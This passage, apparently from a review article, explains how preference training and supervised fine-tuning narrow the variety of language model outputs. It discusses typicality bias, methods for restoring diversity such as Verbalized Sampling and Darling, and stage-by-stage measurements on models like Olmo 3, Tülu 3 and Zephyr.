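Developers usually stop training before the model reaches the optimum, which leaves it between its starting distribution and the target. Xiao and colleagues say that OpenAI appears to rely on early stopping. They accept that this reduces the bias but note that training still pushes the model in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues found that real reward models score the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagree about which is better as when they agree. Training would then amplify a disputed preference about as much as a nearly unanimous one, so the table may understate the effect for disputed pairs.

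DPO has the same optimum in theory, but its training data usually contain only one label per pair. The recorded share preferring the winner is then 100%, so p/(1 − p) is infinite and no value of β limits the odds. In practice, conflicting labels on similar pairs and early stopping limit the odds. A figure such as 98.3% therefore indicates the direction and possible size of the effect, but it is a poor forecast for any particular model.

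### The case for maximising

Most people who ask a chatbot a question want its best answer, not a sample of opinion. Even for matters of taste, reproducing the annotators' split can please fewer users than always giving the majority's choice. If 60% of users want the river and 40% want the thief, a model that always gives the river pleases 60% of them, while one that gives the river 60% of the time and the thief 40% of the time pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

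The mixed model does better when a user asks for several answers and picks one. After five tries, the model that always gives the river metaphor still satisfies 60% of users, while the mixed model has given about 96% of them the metaphor they wanted. Variety is most useful in brainstorming and on hard problems that allow several attempts.

Maximising also helps prevent bad answers. If one good answer scores 3 points more than each of 100 bad ones, and all are equally likely at the start, a model with β = 1 would give the good answer only 17% of the time, because the small probabilities of the bad ones add up. With β = 0.1, it would almost never give a bad one. A real model has far more than 100 bad answers available.

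Label errors strengthen this argument. Slocum and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They put disagreement between raters at 37%, much of it probably noise, and suggest that favouring the majority can correct such errors, as a majority vote would. In their tests, ordinary DPO also did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports that models trained to write several candidate answers in one response covered the correct alternatives better on medical and general questions. Models trained to give a single answer were still more often right with their first choice.

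Xiao and colleagues accept much of this and want a model to match people's preferences only on questions without a single correct answer. Their example is a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers are split 90–10 or 20–80, and it cannot learn this from a model that turns every majority into near-certainty.

### Matching the annotators' split

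Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of 1. The optimal model then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward). With two responses and a perfect reward model, these probabilities exactly match the share of annotators who preferred each response, regardless of the starting model's probabilities.

The plain version failed on real text for the reason the 100 bad answers illustrate. With OPT-1.3B, it produced unreadable sentences with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

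The study measured success by the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. The revised method reduced this divergence by 29% on Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% on OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). These results are encouraging, but the target was the reward model's preferences, not a survey of people. The Llama model's responses also became more than twice as long. The reported entropy, the study's measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so better matching on pairs of responses did not clearly make the output more varied.

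A developer can also set the shares directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) sorts a model's answers into categories and rewards the model for reaching a chosen distribution over them, such as 60% rivers and 40% thieves, alongside its ordinary reward. When the target was uneven, rewards based on KL or a related divergence came closer to it than one based on squared differences. The method avoids inferring the shares from scores, but someone has to choose the categories and their shares.

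### Weighting variety separately

Slocum and colleagues keep both parts of the KL penalty but give each its own weight. In their method, Soft Preference Learning, α multiplies the entropy and β multiplies the cross-entropy. For two responses, the best model gives A a probability proportional to

(starting probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. If β is 0.1, the starting model is equally likely to produce A or B, and 60% of preference labels favour A, the trained model produces A 98.3% of the time when α is 0.1, 88% when α is 0.2, and 60% when α is 1.

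Soft Preference Learning has an effect similar to raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities when it generates text. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often, which can make a sentence incoherent. Soft Preference Learning instead acts on whole responses and keeps them in the same order of likelihood.

Slocum and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. Both stories they show from a DPO model involved a Dr Amelia and her elderly or ailing father. At temperature 1.4, one of the stories broke down into fragments of computer code. With α set to twice β, the new method produced a Dr Alanna with her mother and a Dr Emma Hughes with her sister.

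They then compared the methods on Mistral-7B, using three measures of variety and three of quality. Across all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with ordinary temperature, and on six it beat every other sampling method they tried. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, it outperformed standard DPO by 10%, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. This might be because, when people split 60–40 between two approaches to a geometry problem, a model that always takes the majority's approach will keep failing if only the other one works.

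Quality declined at high values of α. The best results came from settings between ordinary DPO and full proportional representation, which would reproduce the annotators' split.

### Rewarding rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a quality threshold and selects the answer above it that has the highest probability under the starting model. Every other answer above the threshold gets the selected answer's reward plus a bonus for rarity, equal to β times the difference between the logarithms of the two answers' starting probabilities. The bonus exactly offsets the difference in starting probability, so all answers above the threshold are equally likely at the optimum.

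In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often. The results for open-ended questions were less clear. The small chat model Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training and 3.96 after GRPO, a widely used method that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. After training with the two versions of MARA, the averages were 4.14 and 4.62, with margins of error of about 0.25. A measure based on sentence embeddings showed no improvement over GRPO, although quality, as scored by a separate reward model, rose.

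Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how common that answer is among the model's current attempts. They tested this on problems with a known list of valid answers and measured what share of the list the model found. Their method raised the share from GRPO's 16% to 44% for problems about causes, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% for logical rules.

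The method is harder to apply to preference labels. In theory it makes each answer's share proportional to its reward, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Scores of 0 and 1 would give shares of 0% and 100%, while scores of 10 and 11, which express the same preference, would give 48% and 52%. The method also requires a way to determine when two texts count as the same answer.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a classifier to judge whether responses differ in meaning. Their method, Darling, multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun on "bug", the scores of those two are multiplied by two thirds. The table compares Darling with GRPO and with DivPO, a version of DPO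 that prefers unusual responses among the good ones. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model judges the responses.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |

On the smaller model, GRPO improved quality but eliminated more than half of the distinct answers, while Darling improved quality and increased the number of distinct answers. On the 70-billion-parameter model, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 2.31, and Darling raised it to 4.26. Before Darling training, the larger model named Amazon all four times it was asked for one place to buy a leather wallet. After the training, it suggested Fossil once, Bellroy twice and Coach once.

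Some bonuses recover much less of the lost variety. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Sun, Chai and colleagues at Baidu trained Google's Gemma-2B to summarise Reddit posts, with a bonus for choosing words that led to text a small predictor predicted poorly. RLHF raised the average similarity between summaries of the same post from 0.54 to 0.70, and the bonus lowered it only to 0.67. The bonus recovered more of the variety in wording, without reducing the reward score.

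*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method meant to let one model give either a single best answer or many different ones. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles. Each answer earns a reward for differing from the nearest of the others, but only if it passes a quality threshold based on the original model's answers. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Leaving out the role restores ordinary behaviour, which suits questions with one right answer, such as Einstein's birthday. MoDA scored 0.48 on a measure of variety, compared with 0.27 for the best DivPO model, and its average accuracy on general benchmarks was 7 percentage points higher. The training bonus and the variety measure both used distances between sentence embeddings, so some of the gain in variety may come from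 optimising for the measure itself.

Rewarding outputs for being different does not make them match the split in annotators' preferences. A metaphor that 5% of people like can get as large a bonus as one that 40% like, provided both pass the quality threshold. If the threshold comes from a pooled reward model, an answer that a minority loves and the majority dislikes may not pass.

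## The shared preference for familiar text

Pooling and maximising can suppress a minority's choice, but outputs can also narrow when all annotators share a slight preference. Suppose a river metaphor and a thief metaphor are equally good, but every annotator slightly favours the river because it is more familiar, and it gets 55% of the labels. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 points, so the preference could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 labels, it is 0.5 points, and a reward model can learn the preference reliably. Hiring more annotators averages out individual quirks but doesn't remove the tastes they share.

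*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators share a preference for familiar text, which it calls typicality bias. It draws on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. According to the paper, this preference would cause mode collapse even if the reward model and the optimisation were perfect.

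### Measuring the taste

A base model learns to predict ordinary text, so the probability it gives a response is a rough measure of how typical the response is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues assume that annotators' preferences follow a score of the form

r(response) = true quality + α × log(base model's probability of the response)

The weight α is zero if annotators ignore familiarity. If it is positive, they tend to choose the more predictable of two equally good responses.

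To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base measured predictability and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 Base did, each with a margin of 0.07. As a response's advantage in predictability rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

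However, equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A muddled answer may contain no more errors than a clear one, yet be less predictable and less helpful. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when they tried to produce pairs of short stories that differed only in predictability. Raising the temperature made stories less predictable but broke some of them. In one, a river that "hasn't existed for centuries" was both shown on a map and missing from it. Without knowing which was which, the two researchers judged the more predictable story better in six of eight pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic.

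Some of the measured α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for coherent writing, and some may reflect answer length, which the HelpSteer regression did not control for. Later words in a text are usually easier to predict because they have more context, so a longer answer can look more typical per word.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets, using five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These checks did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 had supplied the labels for one of the datasets. There is good evidence that preference labels tend to favour predictable text, but it is much less clear how much of that tendency comes from human taste.

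### How the taste sharpens a distribution

Typicality bias adds α times the logarithm of the starting probability to the reward, if the base model is also the starting model. Because the best possible model weights each starting probability by exp(reward / β), the added term contributes a factor of the starting probability raised to the power α/β. The trained model's probabilities are therefore proportional to

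(starting probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several responses have the same true quality, the second factor is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their shares. Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and equally good responses keep their starting shares. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the share of the response that was already most common.

Suppose that α equals β, so γ is 2, and a model starts out using a river metaphor 50% of the time, a thief metaphor 30% and a debt metaphor 20%. Squaring the shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by this total gives new shares of 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. With γ at 5, the river would reach 92%. This can happen even if no annotator thinks the debt metaphor is worse. But the starting model must already favour the river, because three equally common metaphors would stay equally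 common at any γ.

The measured α of 0.57 cannot be used directly in the formula, because the researchers fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so the equivalent weight is 0.0057. With β at 0.1, that makes γ about 1.06 and raises the river's share from 50% to 51%. With β at 0.01, γ is 1.57 and the share is 59%. Using 0.57 without converting it would make γ 6.7 and the share about 97%, even with β at 0.1. The conversion is rough, since real responses vary in length, but it shows that the HelpSteer result does not establish that typicality bias is strong enough to cause mode collapse.

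### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no training. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so the user should make a request whose typical response is varied. A model asked for a joke about coffee tells its most typical coffee joke. If it is asked for five coffee jokes with their probabilities, it has to produce a set, and a typical set contains different jokes.

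In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety among responses to the same prompt as ordinary requests did, as measured by sentence embeddings. Three ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" all produced stories in which a woman called Elara vanished. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at work. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

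| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all the improvement came from asking for a list. Later studies also give reason to doubt that the probabilities add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) had GPT-4o give up to 100 answers to simple questions with many valid answers. A plain list covered 92.8% of the valid answers, and a list with probabilities covered 87.2%. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

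In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They counted only responses that scored above 95% of the average quality of the model's ordinary answers, so that poor responses could not inflate the variety score. Plain lists often beat Verbalized Sampling and the other existing methods they tried. They suggest this was because they tuned the lists' length and collected up to 512 responses per prompt, many more than earlier studies had. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models imitate random draws, found that lists usually helped but made a one-billion-parameter Llama model worse at nearly every setting.

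The stated probabilities may add little, partly because they do not control what the model does. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes models that can correctly repeat that a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads but do not choose "heads" 70% of the time when asked to flip it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this gap to post-training.

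A program can make the random choice instead. In Geng and colleagues' method, the model lists options for one decision, such as a story's setting, and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision in light of that choice. In open-ended chat, 256 responses per prompt generated this way by Opus 4.8 were 7.1 times as varied as those from ordinary requests. About 55 of these responses were as varied as 256 from plain lists.

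Asking a model for several answers can give each user a varied list, but two users may still get the same list, because the model does not remember what it gave anyone else. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes a way to reduce this repetition in characters' names. A model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes several sets of names with probabilities, and a program chooses a set. Across 20 models, this reduced the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average, and by 95% when the program also kept count of the names it had already used.

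Verbalized Sampling works partly because post-training does not erase a model's other answers. On a poem-writing task, a 70-billion-parameter model from the open Tülu 3 family kept 24% of its base model's variety after DPO when the researchers asked for one poem at a time, and about 67% when they used Verbalized Sampling. With ordinary requests, more than half of the base model's variety was already gone after SFT, before training used any preference labels, so this recovery does not show that annotators' tastes had hidden the other answers. The prompt also does not recover everything, since *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) increased variety even with Verbalized Sampling by restoring some of a model's layers to their state before post-training.

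### Whether trained models acquire the taste

If training on preference labels makes a model favor predictable text, the model might also favor it when judging other texts. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

The models' writing became more predictable after post-training. Stories by the post-trained OLMo 2 models had 7% to 9% lower surprisal per token than stories by their base model, measured with the other family's base model. For Zephyr, the difference was 24% to 25%. Almost all of the change happened during SFT.

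Training hardly changed the models' judgements. When the researchers asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story was as much as one percentage point stronger than its base model's. Allowing for chance, the true increase could have been as large as about five points on pairs that differed widely in predictability.

This result is evidence against a strong version of the typicality hypothesis, but it is indirect. The judges were language models answering a question, not reward models fitted to annotators' labels, and training could make a model write predictably without changing which stories it rates higher. The study also used only ten prompts. Each pair compared stories from different training stages, so a preference for less predictable stories could cancel out a preference for the style of a particular stage. OLMo 2's base model already slightly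 preferred predictable stories, which suggests that a model can learn some of this preference from ordinary text.

Training did change other preferences. When the researchers asked which text was "more creative", Zephyr's SFT model chose a story with its words in random order over the original 87% of the time. Zephyr's preference for longer stories also grew with training, whichever question the researchers asked.

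### Length, layout and typical images

An annotator can see an answer's length and layout before reading it. *Diverging Preferences* found that people often disagree about these features, but a modest average preference is enough to influence a reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list or similar structure, that response won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. These figures may not reflect human preferences alone, since Zhang, Yu and colleagues classify Skywork's labels as a mixture of human and AI judgements.

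Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested how people and reward models respond to such features when little else changes. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people in only about 15% of cases for structure, so a taste for lists does seem to be widely shared, but in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. A company could therefore end up with vague, jargon-filled answers that its annotators would have rejected.

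Reward models for images can similarly exaggerate typicality. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested several automatic scorers, including PickScore and ImageReward, two reward models trained on people's preferences between images. One prompt described a pond scene with an animal and a single small branch behind it. One picture matched the prompt, with a cockroach as the animal, and the other showed a cat but got the branch wrong. On pairs like this, the scorers often gave the picture with the more typical subject a higher score, while people were more likely to choose the one that matched the prompt. An image generator trained to maximize such scores might draw cats whenever a prompt asked for an animal, but the study did not train any generators.

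### Why models write "delve"

Chatbots also overuse some words that are not typical. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", that ChatGPT overused in scientific abstracts and that had become much more common in published abstracts since 2020. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, then compared how a small Llama model completed nearly 10,000 abstracts before and after post-training. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. Typicality bias explains this poorly, because it should favour words that the base model already used often. If annotators caused the increase, they probably liked these words for some other reason.

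To test whether people like the words that post-training had made more common, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants, 90% of them from Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts on the same subject, one with many of these words and one with few. The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest preferred the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. If a model initially wrote both kinds of abstract equally often, training it on this slight preference with β at 0.1 would make it write the favoured kind 72% of the time.

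Other results fit less well. Abstracts containing "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, won only 46.6% of the time. In the 2024 study, participants in India preferred abstracts without the overused words when the alternative had "delve" in its first sentence, perhaps because they associated the word with ChatGPT. Llama's post-training also includes SFT as well as preference tuning, so comparing the model before and after post-training cannot show which made the words more common.

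One popular explanation is the annotators' regional English. Alex Hern wrote in the Guardian in 2024 that "delve" was much more common on "the African web". *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) disputes this claim using corpus data. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English and found no regional variety in which the 21 words were especially common. The corpus has only about a million words for most varieties, so it could miss differences in rare words. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT annotators also does not support the explanation, since the largest groups among the 19 who replied were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

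Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. Annotators tend to be young, and nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have picked up a younger generation's vocabulary. Alternatively, annotators skimming unfamiliar text may treat such words as a sign of quality, and they might do this whatever variety of English they speak.

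## What happens to output variety at each stage of training

Researchers compare the versions of a model that some developers save between training stages to find out which stage narrows its outputs. Some find that most of the loss of variety occurs in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses no preference labels, while others find that it occurs in preference tuning. One team argues that the narrowness was already in the base model.

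### The first reports

In 2022 a researcher writing as Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002 model. Janus asked the model "Are bugs real?" several times, and each time it gave nearly the same reply, saying that the question had no single answer. Many of the words in this reply had a probability above 99%. When Janus asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, an older model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest, while text-davinci-002 made 97 much more likely than any other number.

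In one test, Janus also tried to change the model's reply by replacing its second sentence with a claim that some people naively mistake shadows for substance, then letting the model continue. The reply still ended with exactly the same sentence. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies, and at 1.9 they became nonsense.

The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, changed the title and added a correction. OpenAI had disclosed only that it used the same human feedback data as for InstructGPT, with a "similar but slightly different training method". The post therefore suggests that a model can collapse without RLHF, but it does not rule out the annotators' influence, because a company can use ratings in other ways, such as training a model to imitate only the responses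 that annotators rated highly.

A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Its answers did not concentrate on 97, and on another prompt the base model gave the least varied answers of the three models compared. Both posts relied on a few prompts, and the results varied by prompt.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, ran a controlled experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT or without help. Different writers' essays were more alike when they used InstructGPT, but GPT-3 caused no statistically significant loss of variety. The text people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the loss came mainly from InstructGPT's contributions. OpenAI's contractors had supplied InstructGPT's preference labels, which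 makes this one of the few results on variety that involve human judgements. But InstructGPT had also gone through SFT, and the experiment could not separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF.

O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured variety after each step of training. They distinguished the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs. The distinction matters because a model can spread its predictions across many possible next words and still make the same point every time. They found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two measures differently. Their abstract does not identify who supplied the preferences.

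### Summaries trained on human labels

The clearest test of human preference labels comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. (Robert Kirk, who led this study, is not the Hannah Rose Kirk who led PRISM.) They trained LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts and their summaries for SFT, and trained the reward model on about 64,000 comparisons from annotators whom Stiennon and colleagues had hired at OpenAI.

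The researchers then had each model summarize 500 posts, 16 times each. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT, both in wording and in meaning as measured by sentence embeddings. A third measure, which counts how often outputs contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. The summaries may therefore have converged on the same points and phrases without becoming more logically consistent.

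Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by much less. To see whether the reward model alone could explain this, the researchers tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. This applies the annotators' pooled preferences without changing the language model. Across posts, the chosen summaries measured at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's ordinary output. So the narrowing across posts appeared when reinforcement learning changed the model, not when the reward model merely selected summaries.

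When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, variety among outputs for the same prompt fell further. A stronger penalty should have kept the model closer to its SFT version and so preserved more variety. The result is hard to reconcile with the exact solution to the training objective, which suggests that something in the training process also matters.

The study has two important limits. Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base model's variety, so we cannot tell from their results how much SFT had already removed. They also tested models that follow general instructions, again with human preference labels, and saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, which RLHF tends to produce. The SFT model in that test had also learned to imitate answers from text-davinci-003, which had already gone through RLHF.

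### The same stages with different data

Karouzos and colleagues did include the base model. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics and code to stories and contested questions from PRISM. Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt. They removed the reasoning that Think writes before it answers and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage, averaged across the tasks.

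| Olmo 3 version | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety by the end of SFT and only another 4 points during DPO. The Instruct model lost 38% by the end of SFT and another 23 points during DPO. Both finished with about a third of the base model's variety.

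The two models went through the same kinds of training, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the data. Think's SFT examples all came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, including three OpenAI models, and left out the reasoning.

The 38% figure for Instruct is easy to misread because Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT version, not from the base model. That version had already fallen to 38% of the base model's variety. Training on the broader examples during Instruct's SFT stage raised this to 62%, an increase of 24 percentage points.

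How much variety a stage removes also depends on how much the previous stages left. DPO removed 37% of the variety that Instruct still had, but only about 11% of what Think still had. The small loss in Think does not show that DPO is harmless, because DPO might have removed much more from a model whose outputs were still varied. The preference data also differed somewhat between Instruct and Think, but Karouzos and colleagues think the state of the model after SFT mattered more.

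RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and trains the base model directly with RLVR. It kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, even without a KL penalty, but it also changed less in other respects. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. A language model used as a judge rated their stories no better than the base model's, but rated Think's and Instruct's stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. These results show that this kind of reinforcement learning need not narrow outputs much, but not that a developer could get an assistant as good as Think or Instruct while keeping 93% of the variety.

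The kind of reward mattered too. The RL-Zero version rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the version rewarded for working code kept 88%. In Instruct, RLVR removed only 5 points on average, but on the school mathematics problems it removed 37% of the base model's variety, probably because it led the model to favor one way of solving them.

The loss of variety also differed greatly between tasks. On questions from PRISM, where people often disagree, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety. On stories, the effective number of different outputs out of 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both the Think and Instruct models. On other tasks, some of the loss came from removing wrong answers.

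Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's reasoning before it answers caused the narrowing. They made the model answer directly by filling in an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by as much as 32 points on some tasks, but the answers remained almost as similar to one another as before, except for a slight recovery in variety on stories. The narrowing was therefore a lasting effect of training rather than of the output format.

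### Three measures of one model

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, concludes that DPO is the main cause of collapse. The evidence comes largely from Zephyr, a chat model built from the base model Mistral-7B using SFT and then DPO. Liu asked each version 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and collected ten answers to each question.

Liu sorted the answers into what he called semantic clusters, but the main method compares spelling. It lists every pair of neighbouring characters in two answers and divides the number of pairs the answers share by the number that appear in either. If the result is at least 0.4, the answers go into the same cluster. Two answers that make the same point in different words will usually end up in different clusters.

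| Zephyr | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clusters among ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Questions with all ten answers in one cluster | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Average entropy per token | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |

By the first measure, SFT and DPO each removed a little over 0.6 clusters. Only the other two rows suggest that DPO reduced variety more than SFT did. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a change from three questions to eight, too small to rule out chance. The entropy of the next-token predictions is stronger evidence. It fell by 0.12 during SFT and by 0.28 during DPO, so DPO accounts for 70% of the total fall. Zephyr shows why O'Mahony and colleagues separated the two kinds of variety: DPO made the model's next-token predictions much less varied but reduced the variety of its finished answers no more than SFT had.

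Liu repeated the test on Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1. The average number of clusters fell from 9.46 to 9.02 during SFT, then recovered most of that loss, rising to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. Liu takes the contrast with Zephyr as a sign that the effect of DPO depends on the training recipe, including the preference data.

The largest loss Liu found was in Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba. The base version averaged 9.26 clusters per question, and the finished assistant averaged 3.58. Alibaba did not release a version from between SFT and preference tuning, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each stage contributed.

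### Metaphors added to the training data

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the origin of the narrowing in the training stages before preference tuning. They took 100 open-ended prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* and collected 50 answers to each from two sizes of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt, where a higher number means less variety.

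| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after SFT and that later stages add only modestly to it. In support of this, the prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT were nearly always the most uniform after DPO and RLVR as well. But the size of DPO's effect depends on how variety is measured. If it is measured as the distance from perfect similarity, DPO removed about a third of the variety that remained in both Tülu models and about 15% in both Olmo models. The smaller Tülu model's score of 0.706 after SFT is also close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers with different ideas, although the two sets of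 scores may not be strictly comparable. The comparison cannot show how much SFT contributed because it has no score for the base models, which do not reliably answer such prompts.

To find out whether SFT creates convergence or reveals it, the researchers fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[subject] is a [image]". The metaphors avoided the five test subjects (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any image that might influence the results. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors about each subject. On average, the most common image for a subject appeared in 39% of that subject's metaphors. Time was most often a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. The 30 examples had taught the model a format, so the most common images must have come from elsewhere, most likely pretraining.

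The researchers then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each subject. When this metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, such as the thief for time, the image appeared in only 1% to 12% of the new metaphors. When it used an unlikely image taken from food, such as a sandwich for time, the model never used it. The model still described time as a river in 48% of cases, although its training had included the sandwich metaphor as the answer to exactly the same request.

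Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. One of their own results goes against the second half of this claim: the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when they put five to seven copies of it into the data, less than 1% of the examples. A large SFT dataset probably contains few metaphors about time, but it may repeat a stock opening, a story structure or a character's name thousands of times. The experiment therefore shows only that a single unusual example has little effect, not that SFT cannot teach a model new habits.

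### Narrow answers from base models

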